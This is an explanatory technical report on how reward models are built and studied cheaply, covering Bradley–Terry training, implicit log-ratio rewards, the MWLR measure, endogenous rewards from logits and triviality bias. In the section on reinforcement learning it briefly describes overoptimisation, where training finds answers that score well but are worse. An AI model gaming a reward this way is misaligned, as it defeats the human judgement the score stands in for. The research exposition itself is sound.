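# Building cheap reward models from base language models to study how reward models work, and whether the findings transfer

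## What a reward model is and why researchers build cheap ones

A reward model is a language model altered to score text instead of writing it. Given a prompt and an answer, it returns a single number meant to measure how good the answer is. AI companies use these numbers to train chatbots, in a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) breaks the process into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgements about which answers are better and fit a reward model to those judgements. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

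In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check an answer, and developers may use that check as the reward. Reward models remain useful for the many preferences that simple rules cannot capture (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, *Skywork-Reward-V2*). Their mistakes matter because a chatbot trained on a faulty score tends to learn the fault. Yet Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, found little research on reward models themselves. Developers had mostly treated them as a disposable step in making a chatbot, and few were public. That began to change with *RewardBench* (2024), the first benchmark and public ranking for reward models.

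### From predicting tokens to giving a score

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token it computes a long list of numbers, the hidden state, and revises it layer by layer. An output layer then turns the final hidden state into one value for every token in the vocabulary, and these values determine how likely each token is to come next. The vocabulary has roughly 128,000 tokens in Meta's Llama 3 models and 256,000 in Google's Gemma models.

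To make a reward model, a developer removes the output layer and puts a single weight vector *w* in its place. The score is then

r = w·h + b

Here *h* is the hidden state at the last token of the answer, *w·h* means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results, and *b* is a constant. Together *w* and *b* form the scoring head. These models process text from left to right, so the score is read at the last token, the only one whose hidden state can reflect the whole prompt and answer.

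The change is tiny compared with the size of the model. Nadaf (2026) works with a reward model named Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 in *reward-lens*, a software library for looking inside reward models. The model has 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and 32 layers, and its hidden state is 4,096 numbers long. Its scoring head therefore has 4,096 weights plus the constant, while the old output layer had about half a billion weights. Everything underneath is still a language model, with whatever it learned from its earlier training. The last step from *h* to *r* is simple arithmetic, so explaining a score is mostly a matter of explaining how the model arrives at *h*.

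The single-score design is the most common and matters most in what follows, but there are others. ArmoRM, which Nadaf also examines, has 19 scoring directions for different qualities and mixes them according to the prompt. Process reward models score each step of a solution, and generative reward models write a verdict in words.

### Learning from pairs

The training data consist of preference pairs: a prompt with two answers, one marked as better. To get from comparisons to numbers, developers usually borrow a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It takes the probability that one answer beats another to depend only on the gap between their scores:

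P(better beats worse) = σ(r(better) − r(worse)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The Bradley–Terry loss, which training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of this probability:

loss = −log σ(r(better) − r(worse))

Suppose the model gives the better answer 2.0 and the worse one 0.5. The gap is 1.5, so the probability σ(1.5) is about 0.82 and the loss is about 0.20. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.18 and the loss 1.70. Two equal scores give a loss of 0.69. The training update to the scores is about four and a half times as strong for the wrongly ordered pair as for the correctly ordered one, so training works mainly on the pairs that the model still gets wrong.

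The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing, and the constant *b* cancels out. A score of 2.0 means nothing by itself. Both answers in a pair share a prompt, so the loss also doesn't tie the scores for one prompt to those for another. Anyone studying a reward model therefore has to be careful when comparing raw scores across prompts, and even more careful across models.

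The loss also never quite reaches zero, so widening the gap between the two scores lowers it a little further even when the pair is already ordered correctly. According to Lambert, most developers go through the data only once to avoid overfitting, or fitting the quirks of the training examples. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a reward model that NVIDIA built with the recipe above and used in training its own language models. NVIDIA started from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, put a linear scoring head on its last hidden layer and trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. Training for more than one pass gave worse results.

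### What the score is for

The simplest use is best-of-N sampling. A language model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. The language model has to generate N times as many answers, but its weights don't change.

Reinforcement learning changes the weights. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely in future. Left unchecked, this can go wrong, because the reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement. Training may find answers that score well and are in fact worse, a failure known as overoptimisation. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the language model as it was before this stage, which they call the reference model. Training then tries to maximise

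average score − λ · KL(new model ‖ reference model)

where λ sets how heavily the drift counts. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a given prompt,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · log(P(y) / Q(y))

with the sum running over all possible answers *y*, *P* for the new model and *Q* for the reference model. It is zero when the two models agree exactly. It grows as the new model puts its probability on answers that the reference model would rarely have written.

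This trade-off has an exact solution, which Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) set out in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. The best new model multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by e^(r/λ), then rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, the two answers from before score 2.0 and 0.5. If they are the only options and the reference model writes each half the time, then with λ = 1 the new model writes the higher-scoring one 82% of the time, at a divergence of 0.22. Halving λ raises this to 95%, at a divergence of 0.50. The equation can also be solved for r, so two language models together define an implicit reward.

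### What full training costs

Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of eight reward models that the company Skywork AI released in July 2025, shows how much data and hardware a serious effort involves. The models have between 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources. They used 64 Nvidia H800 chips to train the models on the 26 million pairs that passed their checks.

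Software did most of the checking. People fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, but even that took a team of under 20 annotators roughly nine months. They produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 each, or about 100,000 annotations for perhaps $10,000 to $70,000, excluding computing costs. Companies that collect new human judgements can spend hundreds of thousands of dollars, or millions, according to Lambert.

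Some strong earlier reward models needed less data. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model Nadaf studied and the 70-billion-parameter INF-ORM were each trained on about 80,000 pairs, while InternLM2-7B-Reward was trained on more than 2.4 million. The quality of the pairs seems to matter more than the number. In a preliminary run, Liu and colleagues found that 290,000 of their curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to outperform INF-ORM, the best earlier open model.

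*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which presents a set of human-labelled preference data, reports that its English reward model took 24 hours to train on a machine with eight H100 chips. Training on Skywork's preference data took 64 hours, and reinforcement learning with the English reward model took 900. Generative reward models take much longer to train than ordinary Bradley–Terry models. *RLBFF* (2025) lists 512 machine-hours for a generative model and 30 for a Bradley–Terry model. A well-funded university group could therefore train one Bradley–Terry model, but usually not dozens, each with its own carefully checked data.

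### Why researchers want something cheaper

At the other end of the scale, *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) trained a reward model to rank plans for undoing damage that an AI agent had caused on a computer. Fine-tuning Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters, on 1,130 examples took 20 to 30 minutes on one modest A10G chip. *ResponseRank* (2025) studied how to learn from the strength of preferences, and each full run of its main text experiments took about an hour and a half on a single H100.

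At that price, a researcher can train many copies and change one thing at a time. Christian and colleagues (2026) studied whether a reward model keeps the values of the language model it is built from. They trained small reward models from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion, using the same data and settings. They repeated this with two sources of data and with amounts from 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, saving a snapshot every 1,000 training steps. Any consistent difference between the Llama and Gemma versions must come from the original language models, and the snapshots show when that difference shrinks or grows.

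Researchers can rarely rerun a full-scale project with parts removed. Liu and colleagues could not do so for their whole pipeline, because each round depends on the one before and annotation takes so long. They ran their controlled tests of the annotation method only on the first round.

Comparing reward models that others have already trained is a poor substitute for building new ones, because existing models differ in their data, starting point and training method all at once. They are also not fully independent. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on the RewardBench ranking shared the same underlying model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data. Ten such models may therefore provide far less evidence than ten independent ones would.

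Researchers also build their own reward models because tracing how a model produces a score requires its weights and hidden states, which companies with closed reward models do not release. Even when the weights are public, the training data may be secret, as with InternLM2's 2.4 million pairs. And even when the data is public, nobody knows for certain why the annotators made their choices. If a researcher concludes that a reward model favours confident answers, there may be no independent way to check this. Researchers who write the labels themselves can make them follow a known rule and test whether the analysis finds it.

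A small, hastily trained reward model may not work like a large, carefully trained one. Size alone affects accuracy. On *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a harder successor to the original benchmark, the Skywork-Reward-V2 model built on Qwen3-0.6B scored 61.3 out of 100 and the one built on Qwen3-8B scored 78.2, although both were trained on the same 26 million pairs. These scores don't show whether the two models work in different ways, and experiments are needed to find out how far findings carry over from cheap models to expensive ones.

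### Some words with two meanings

Researchers use "base model" loosely. Often it means a model trained only to predict the next token. For instance, Liu and colleagues' table comparing versions of Llama-3.1-8B contrasts "Base" with "Instruct", the version tuned to follow instructions. But the term is also used for whatever model a reward model is built from, as in the title of *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025). Christian and colleagues call both the pretrained and the instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Gemma base models. The difference matters because an instruction-tuned model may already have gone through preference training, and some of what its reward model favours may come from that training. Here, a *pretrained model* is one trained only to predict the next token, and a *starting model* is whatever model a reward model is built from, tuned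 or not.

The term "production" causes a similar problem. Nadaf calls Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 and ArmoRM "production reward models", but in this report they are *released reward models*, meaning that they are fully trained and free to download. A *production reward model* is one that a developer has used to train a deployed AI system, and most of those are closed. A *testbed* is a reward model built cheaply to study how reward models work.

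There are four main ways to build a testbed, and they differ in how much they train:

- Compare the probabilities that two existing language models assign to an answer, which gives an implicit reward and trains nothing.
- Read a reward from a single existing model without changing its weights, which again trains nothing.
- Freeze the starting model and train only the scoring head, which for a hidden state of 4,096 numbers means 4,097 adjustable values at most.
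- Fine-tune a small model on labels that follow a planted rule, which trains the scoring head together with some or all of the weights beneath it.

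## Computing a reward from the probabilities of two existing models

The testbed that takes the least compute requires no training. A researcher takes two existing language models, computes the probability each assigns to an answer, and uses the logarithm of the ratio as the answer's reward. The justification is that reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the original model has an exact solution, from which a researcher can recover the reward using the models from before and after training.

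### From a reward to a model, and back

Call the model before training π₁ and the model after training π₂, and write π₁(y|x) for the probability that model 1 gives answer *y* to prompt *x*. Christian and colleagues (2026) write the strength of the drift penalty as 1/β, which is the λ of the earlier formula. For a single prompt, training looks for the model π that maximises

Σ π(y|x) · r(x, y) − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₁)

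A larger β means a weaker penalty. With exp(z) as another way to write e^z, the solution given earlier becomes

π₂(y|x) = π₁(y|x) · exp(β · r(x, y)) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ π₁(y|x) · exp(β · r(x, y))

To see why nothing does better, multiply the objective by β and use the definition of π₂ to replace r. What remains is

log Z(x) − KL(π ‖ π₂)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is a divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when π equals π₂, so the best model is π₂.

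Taking logarithms and solving for r gives the implicit reward:

r(x, y) = (1/β) · log(π₂(y|x) / π₁(y|x)) + (1/β) · log Z(x)

The last term is very hard to compute because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. But it is the same for all answers to one prompt, so it cancels when researchers compare those answers, though not when they compare answers to different prompts.

The earlier example with two answers illustrates the formula. Model 1 wrote each answer half the time, the scores were 2.0 and 0.5, and training with β = 1 moved the probabilities to 81.8% and 18.2%. The log-ratios are log(0.818/0.5) = 0.49 and log(0.182/0.5) = −1.01, which differ by 1.5, as the original scores did. Adding the missing constant, log Z = 1.51, gives the original scores of 2.0 and 0.5.

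### Where the idea comes from, and a trap in the notation

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) uses this formula to avoid building a separate reward model. It replaces the score in the Bradley–Terry loss with the log-ratio. The constant cancels, leaving a loss that trains the language model directly on preference pairs. The paper also proves that this loses no generality. Rewards that differ only by an amount fixed for each prompt predict the same preferences and lead to the same trained model, and under mild assumptions every family of rewards that differ only in this way includes one that is a log-ratio.

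Models trained this way still serve as reward models. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models handle diverse preferences, describes a method that subtracts the reference model's log-probability from the trained model's at each token of an answer and adds up the differences. This requires both models, and developers don't always release the reference model.

These papers define β differently. Rafailov and colleagues use β for the strength of the penalty, so their solution contains exp(r/β) and their reward is β times the log-ratio. Christian and colleagues (2026) use β for the inverse of the penalty strength in their training objective, but they print the implicit reward as β times the log-ratio, where their own equations give 1/β. In the two-answer example with a penalty of 0.5, their β is 2 and the log-ratios differ by 3.0, so the rewards should differ by 1.5, but the printed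 formula gives 6.0. The error multiplies every score by the same factor, so it doesn't change the ranking of answers or affect their results, but it would matter to someone comparing the size of scores across papers. For two off-the-shelf models, β is usually unknown and the scale of the reward is arbitrary.

### Any two models define a reward

The last step doesn't require model 2 to have been trained from model 1. If the reward is defined as the log-ratio of any two language models' probabilities, penalised training of the first model on that reward would, by construction, produce the second. The main condition is that neither model gives zero probability to an answer the other can write, and language models meet it because their output layer gives every token a nonzero probability. Christian and colleagues (2026) can therefore ask which reward would turn Google's Gemma into Meta's Llama,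 although nobody made Llama that way. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) starts from the same fact to compare implicit rewards with explicit reward models, a comparison that belongs with the training of scoring heads.

The identity holds for every pair of models, so it can't be used to infer how a model was produced or whether the reward measures quality. For example, a model trained to write worse answers would define a reward that favours bad answers. Experiments are needed to tell whether a particular log-ratio tracks anything useful.

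Some experiments suggest that it often does when the pair is a pretrained model and its own fine-tuned version. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, computed the log-ratio between a small chatbot and the pretrained model it was fine-tuned from, then added it to the log-probabilities of a much larger pretrained model. For example, they used two Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters to steer one with 70 billion. Averaged over three model families and two sets of prompts, the combination achieved nearly 70% of the gain in factual accuracy that the large chatbot had over the small one, with GPT-4 as the judge. The large model supplied the knowledge, and the log-ratio carried over enough of the small chatbot's behaviour to make that knowledge usable. In one of the three families, the chatbots were Vicuna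 models, which had learned by imitating shared ChatGPT conversations, so the log-ratio captures what fine-tuning changed whether or not the fine-tuning used a reward.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RFG*, tested the link to quality more directly. They used diffusion language models, which fill in blanked-out tokens in any order, and pushed each fine-tuned model further in the direction of the log-ratio between it and its pretrained version. With no extra training, the average score of one model, LLaDA-Instruct, rose from 37.8 to 39.3 on a mathematics benchmark and from 39.0 to 40.7 on a programming benchmark. These gains are small, but they appeared in every model and benchmark tested. As a control, the researchers contrasted each fine-tuned model with itself when the prompt was hidden, which takes the same amount of computing. On short answers to school mathematics problems, this control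 lowered the score of another model, Dream 7B Instruct, from 67.9 to 63.6, while the log-ratio raised it to 74.2. These tasks have checkable answers, so it remains unclear whether a log-ratio also tracks the vaguer qualities that reward models usually score.

### Scoring every one-word answer

To study an implicit reward, a researcher needs answers to score, and any hand-picked list may miss the interesting ones. Christian and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by scoring every token in the vocabulary as a complete answer, mainly to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The tokens include words in many languages, word fragments, pieces of computer code, emoji and blank space. Scoring them all gives a full ranking of one-token answers, so the highest-scoring one can't be missed. The method uses no random sampling, so the result doesn't depend on chance or on sampling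 settings.

The ranking also reveals preferences that few people would think to test for. One reward model built on Gemma scored "sonder", an obscure word coined in 2012, above both "wonder" and "hope".

The researchers devised this method for explicit reward models, where it is slow because each token has to pass through the model as a separate answer. A single question takes as many runs as the vocabulary has tokens. The method takes very little compute for an implicit reward, because a language model computes the probabilities of all possible next tokens in one run. One run of each model therefore gives the log-ratio for every token they share. Christian and colleagues (2026) wrote 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst, to make sure that their results did not depend on one choice of words. A pair of small language models can process all 54 in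 108 runs.

### Why the raw ratio fails, and a repair

The log-ratio has a fault that appears when scoring the whole vocabulary. Almost every token is a bad answer to almost every question and has a probability close to zero under both models, and the ratio between two such small probabilities can be enormous.

Let p be a token's probability under model 1 and q its probability under model 2. If a plausible word has p = 0.10 and q = 0.30, its log-ratio, log(q/p), is log 3, or 1.10. If a junk token has p = 0.000000001 and q = 0.000001, its log-ratio is log 1,000, or 6.91. The junk token ranks far above the plausible word, although model 2 would write it only once in a million answers. The vocabulary has tens of thousands of such tokens, so they can fill both ends of the ranking.

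Researchers had already met this problem in methods for generating text. *Contrastive Decoding* (2022), which picks tokens by comparing a strong model with a weak one, first discards every token that the strong model considers too improbable. Mitchell and colleagues tried the milder step of switching off the adjustment for tokens outside the small chatbot's most probable set. When that set covered 95% of the probability, factual errors fell slightly, from 0.300 to 0.289 per prompt, but stricter cut-offs of 90% and 80% raised them to about 0.35. The researcher has to choose the cut-off, and the results can depend on that choice.

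Christian and colleagues (2026) instead weight the log-ratio by the token's average probability under the two models. They call the result the mixture-weighted log-ratio, or MWLR:

MWLR = ½ · (p + q) · (log q − log p)

The plausible word now scores ½ × 0.40 × 1.10 = 0.22, and the junk token scores about ½ × 0.000001 × 6.91 = 0.0000035. The plausible word's score is more than 60,000 times as high, and no threshold was needed.

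MWLR is no longer the reward in the identity, so putting it into exp(β·r) would not turn model 1 into model 2. It also picks out the tokens that account for most of the visible difference between two models, which may not be the tokens whose odds changed most. For example, a word that rises from 0.1% to 1% has become ten times as likely but scores only 0.013, while a word that rises from 30% to 40% scores 0.10.

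### Testing the repair on a planted preference

The formula is one of several reasonable ones. To choose among them, Christian and colleagues (2026) created a difference between two models and checked which measures could detect it. They fine-tuned the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B to answer with one of ten words that a psychologists' dictionary lists under respect for authority, including "obedience", "hierarchy", "duty" and "tradition". They paired each word with 36 versions of the question about the best thing and trained the model on the resulting 360 examples for 50 passes. On nine held-out questions, the fine-tuned model always answered with one of the ten words.

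The researchers then compared the original and altered models using eight measures. A perfect measure would rank the ten planted words as its top ten. The table shows each measure applied to the plausible word and the junk token from the example above. The last column shows whether the measure found all ten planted words when the test questions used the same chat template as the training data. A chat template is the fixed layout, with special markers, put around each message for a chatbot.

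| Measure | Formula | Plausible word | Junk token | Found all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw log-ratio | log q − log p | 1.10 | 6.91 | no |
| Floor at −20 | max(log q, −20) − max(log p, −20) | 1.10 | 6.18 | no |
| Floor at −10 | max(log q, −10) − max(log p, −10) | 1.10 | 0 | yes |
| Weighted by p | p · (log q − log p) | 0.11 | 6.9 × 10⁻⁹ | no |
| Weighted by q | q · (log q − log p) | 0.33 | 6.9 × 10⁻⁶ | yes |
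| Mixture-weighted (MWLR) | ½(p + q) · (log q − log p) | 0.22 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ | yes |
| Weighted by geometric mean | √(pq) · (log q − log p) | 0.19 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | no |
| Jensen–Shannon | ½(q · log(q/m) − p · log(p/m)), m = ½(p + q) | 0.095 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ | yes |

Weighting by p suppresses junk better than any other weighted measure but still fails, so suppressing junk is not enough. It probably fails because the planted words were rare answers before fine-tuning. If a planted word's probability rises from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10, weighting by p gives it a score of only 0.00001. An ordinary word that rises from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 scores six times as high. MWLR gives the planted word 0.58 and the ordinary word 0.0001.

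When the test questions lacked the matching template, MWLR and weighting by q tied for best. The paper's main text says that MWLR outperformed every other measure, but the appendix reports this tie. The researchers preferred MWLR because it is symmetrical. If the two models swap places, every MWLR score keeps its size and changes sign, so the ranking reverses. Weighting by q gives the plausible word 0.33 in one direction and −0.11 in the other, so the two rankings may not be exact reverses of each other.

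MWLR also produced no false positives in this test. The researchers averaged its scores over each of ten lists of moral vocabulary, and only the list they had taken the planted words from had an average different from zero.

The test was easy, though, because fifty passes over ten words produce an obvious change, and it covered only one model and one tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. The result is good evidence that MWLR finds large differences and leaves out junk, but weaker evidence about how it handles subtle differences or two models that differ in hundreds of ways at once.

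### Which two models to compare

The meaning of the reward depends on which two models are used. When one is trained by direct preference optimisation and the other is its reference model, training adjusts the log-ratio of their probabilities directly, so this pair is the closest of the options to an ordinary reward model.

A pretrained model and its own instruction-tuned version are easier to find and normally share a tokenizer, but their log-ratio captures everything that tuning changed, including much besides values. Christian and colleagues (2025) listed the most probable first tokens of several Gemma models for the "greatest thing" question. The list began with "The", "A", "I" and "Well" for the pretrained Gemma 2 2B, and with "Love", a pair of asterisks (the code for bold text), "Life" and "Hope" for the tuned version. A log-ratio between the two would largely reflect that the tuned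 model has learned to answer the question straight away. It would also include any effect of the prompt format, because the researchers had to give one version a chat template and the other a plain line of dialogue.

Comparing models at the same stage of training, such as two instruction-tuned models from different companies, removes much of that problem. Christian and colleagues (2026) used MWLR in this way to trace a difference in values between Llama and Gemma reward models back to the language models they were built from. The reward is then purely relative, because neither model is a neutral baseline. A high score for a word shows that one model is more likely to write it than the other, and if both models answer "Love" 40% of the time, "Love" scores zero.

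### Mismatched vocabularies and very short answers

Two model families usually have different tokenizers, so a token-by-token comparison can cover only the tokens they share. Llama 3 and Gemma 2 share 85,517 tokens, about two-thirds of Llama's vocabulary and one-third of Gemma's.

Two models may use even a shared token differently. When Christian and colleagues (2026) compared Llama 3.2 3B with Gemma 2 2B, the 15 tokens that leaned most towards Llama included "Un", "Cur", "Har", "Lib" and "Wis", which look like the beginnings of longer words. Gemma's vocabulary has a single token for "Wisdom". If Llama writes the same word as "Wis" followed by "dom", then "Wis" will lean towards Llama even when both models are equally likely to answer "Wisdom". The token that leaned most towards Gemma was a pair of asterisks, which reflects how Gemma formats its answers. Capital letters and leading spaces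 cause a milder version of the problem, because "Love" and "love" are separate tokens and divide the word's probability between them. For individual words of interest, the researchers averaged the scores over all such variants. Anyone using the method should read the list of top tokens before trusting a summary of it, and should check that a result still holds without the fragments and formatting marks.

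The restriction to one-token answers is harder to remove, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens already gives more than 16 billion two-token answers. Christian and colleagues (2025) searched for longer answers with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm that starts from a string of tokens and repeatedly swaps some of them to raise or lower the score. The extreme strings it found for one explicit reward model had similar themes to the one-word results, but many were ungrammatical, and this kind of search isn't guaranteed to find the true extremes. Few of the questions people ask chatbots have one-word answers. A single word also lacks the context that often decides whether it is acceptable, as with words about sex or ethnic groups.

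MWLR does not work for long answers. If each of 100 tokens has a probability of one half, the whole answer has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, and weighting by that number would shrink every score to almost zero. For full answers, researchers therefore use the raw log-ratio, summed over the tokens as in *RMGAP*. The junk problem is less severe there, because answers written by a person or a chatbot contain few extremely improbable tokens. Different tokenizers also matter less, because each model can split the same text in its own way before the researcher sums its log-probabilities.

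## Reading a reward from a single model without changing its weights

The log-ratio needs two models, and its meaning depends on which two a researcher picks. To study a single model, a researcher can use the probability it gives to an answer, or prompt it to judge whether the answer is good and read its reply. A few labelled examples in the prompt can improve that reply without changing any weights.

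### Treating a model's logits as rewards

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, argue that every language model trained to predict the next token already contains a reward model, and they call the reward they extract from it the endogenous reward. In reinforcement learning, the Q-value of an action is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes that action and then acts as well as possible. In "soft" reinforcement learning, the agent also earns a bonus for staying unpredictable, and its best strategy is to pick each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q). A language model picks each token with a probability proportional to exp(logit), where the logit is the score its output layer gives that token. Li and colleagues therefore treat the logits as Q-values.

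They support this with a proof about inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain an expert's behaviour. If the training text is treated as the expert's behaviour, one version of this problem has the same objective as next-token prediction, so a model that is optimal for one is also optimal for the other.

Write *s* for the text so far and *s′* for the text after adding token *a*. With the temperature set to 1, the definitions are

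V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)), summed over the vocabulary

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′)

V(s) is the total the agent can expect from *s* onwards, so the token's own reward is its Q-value minus what is still to come. The rule for picking tokens gives log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which turns the reward into

r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s′)

When a researcher adds this up over a whole answer *y* to a prompt *x*, every V in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus. What remains is

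r(x, y) = log π(y|x) + V(x) − V(end)

Li and colleagues set V(end) to zero, and V(x) depends only on the prompt, so ranking answers to one prompt by total endogenous reward gives the same order as ranking them by log-probability.

Suppose an answer has two tokens, with log-probabilities of −1.0 and −0.5, and V is 20 for the prompt, 23 after the first token and 0 after the second. The first token's reward is −1.0 + 20 − 23 = −4.0, and the second's is −0.5 + 23 − 0 = 22.5. The rewards add up to 18.5, which is the answer's log-probability, −1.5, plus the prompt's V of 20.

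The rewards of single tokens mean much less than their total. Adding 5 to every logit at one step leaves the probabilities and the training loss unchanged, but it raises V there by 5, which shifts 5 points of reward from one token to the next. The derivation also pads all answers to the same length with end-of-text tokens and takes V to be zero after the last one. A real model's logits don't produce that zero, so the researcher has to set it by hand. Otherwise V(end) differs between answers and can change their ranking.

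The proof also assumes that the training text comes from near-optimal experts, as the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes. This is a strong assumption, since much of the text on the internet does not come from such experts. For a model trained on ordinary text, a high endogenous reward means that an answer is typical of that text, but not necessarily good. *LC-ERD* (2026), which builds on the method, says the reward captures the logical consistency of the training data, but the algebra supports only the weaker claim that it captures likelihood.

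### How well it scored, and what the experiments measured

Li and colleagues tested the method with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on RM-Bench, a benchmark built around subtle errors and distracting differences in style. The method picked the better answer 70.2% of the time, compared with 70.1% for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and 64.6% for the same Qwen model answering a yes-or-no question about each answer. Its advantage came from chat, where it scored 84.7% and the Skywork model scored 69.5%. It scored 56.7% in mathematics and 53.2% in programming, both slightly below the Skywork model and not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

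Instructions also change the score. The researchers placed a description of the desired kind of answer before the conversation and tested the method on preferences from four fields. On the academic preferences, the method matched 76.9% with the description for academic work and 30.4% with the one for entertainment.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is instruction-tuned, so these results don't show that the reward comes from next-token training. Li and colleagues also weighted the sum toward early tokens, because these influence later ones. They multiplied the reward of the *t*-th token by γ^(t−1), with γ = 0.95 in most experiments. On RM-Bench they used γ = 0.93 and a minimum weight of 0.03, so the first 50 tokens of a 500-token answer get about half the total weight.

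With a discount, the V terms no longer cancel. For an answer of T tokens and no minimum weight, the total becomes

Σ γ^(t−1) · log π_t + V_1 − (1 − γ) · Σ γ^(t−2) · V_t

where log π_t is the log-probability of the *t*-th token, V_t is the value just before it, and the second sum starts at t = 2. The result now depends on the overall size of the logits, which next-token training doesn't determine. The benchmark scores therefore belong to a different quantity from the one in the proof, and the experiments section gives no undiscounted score for comparison.

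Li and colleagues also used a frozen copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a pretrained model specialised in mathematics, as the reward for training the same model. Training raised the model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 33.0 to 38.8. With γ = 0.95, the first 20 tokens of a long solution carry 64% of the weight and the 200th token has a weight of 0.00004, so the reward can hardly have measured whether the final answer was right. Part of the gain may have come from tidier writing. In the paper's printed example, the original model's output turns into nonsense and Python code, while the trained model gives a short solution. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) lists other rewards that need no correct answers, including majority votes and random numbers. A run with random rewards would have been a useful control.

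### Why the reward favours short and predictable text

A token's log-probability is never above zero, so an extra token can never raise an answer's total. An answer of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, scores −13.9. An answer of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, scores −44.6, although each of its tokens is more predictable. Dividing by length reverses the ranking, with scores of −0.69 and −0.22, but it also rewards padding. Once a phrase has appeared several times, the model may predict the next repetition almost perfectly, so repeating it raises the average.

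Training on the reward makes this worse. The earlier formula for the best model under a drift penalty of strength λ multiplies each answer's probability by e^(r/λ). If *r* is the answer's log-probability under the original model π₁, the result is proportional to

π₁(y|x)^(1 + 1/λ)

With λ = 1, this squares every probability before rescaling, so an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely. With λ = 0.1, it becomes 2,048 times as likely. In both cases, probability shifts toward the answers the model was already most likely to write.

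In *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) observed this in creative and professional writing and named it triviality bias. They fine-tuned a model on good writing, froze a copy, and used the average log-probability under that copy as the reward. Training with this reward raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 83.1 to 84.5 on LongBench-Write, a test of writing long texts, but lowered it from 85.8 to 84.7 on a text-generation test from HelloBench. The model's output became less varied as training went on, and some texts grew wordier and more repetitive.

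Their correction brings back a second model. Let *p* be a token's probability under the model fine-tuned on good writing and *q* its probability under the same model before that fine-tuning. The corrected reward is

log p + 3 · (1 − p)² · log(p/q)

A token with p = 0.99 and q = 0.98 gets −0.01, almost all of it from the first term. A less predictable token that the fine-tuning made more likely, with p = 0.30 and q = 0.10, gets −1.20 + 1.61 = 0.41, so it now ranks above the first token. With this reward, the two writing scores rose to 86.3 and 86.4. Using only the second term lowered the LongBench-Write score to 76.2, below its level before reinforcement learning.

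Wang and colleagues also compared the rewards directly, using sentences that three chatbots had picked as the best in 10,000 texts. Under the plain reward, the picked sentences averaged −1.11, slightly lower than the −1.08 for the others. Under the corrected reward, they averaged −0.80, higher than the −0.93 for the others. Chatbots also judged the writing benchmarks, so all this evidence depends on language models' judgments of writing quality.

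### Confidence in the final answer

Most tokens in a mathematical solution provide little evidence about whether it is correct, so *Confidence as a Reward* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) scores only the final answer. It gives the model the question and the worked solution, then averages the probabilities the model assigns to the final answer's tokens.

Their main test was RewardMATH, which pairs each problem with one correct and nine incorrect solutions, so random guessing succeeds 10% of the time. The table shows how often each method picked the correct solution.

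| Method | Correct solution picked (%) |
|---|---|
| Average log-probability of the whole solution, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2.1 |
| Score out of five written by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13.3 |
| Probability of "Yes" or "No", Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 16.6 |
| Confidence in the final answer, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 27.1 |
| Confidence in the final answer, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 40.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (released reward model) | 22.2 |
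| InternLM2-7B-Reward (released reward model) | 37.3 |

The first row shows a risk of using the endogenous reward without a discount. The length-averaged log-probability of the whole solution did much worse than guessing, so the correct solution was rarely the most predictable one. The useful signal was in the last few tokens.

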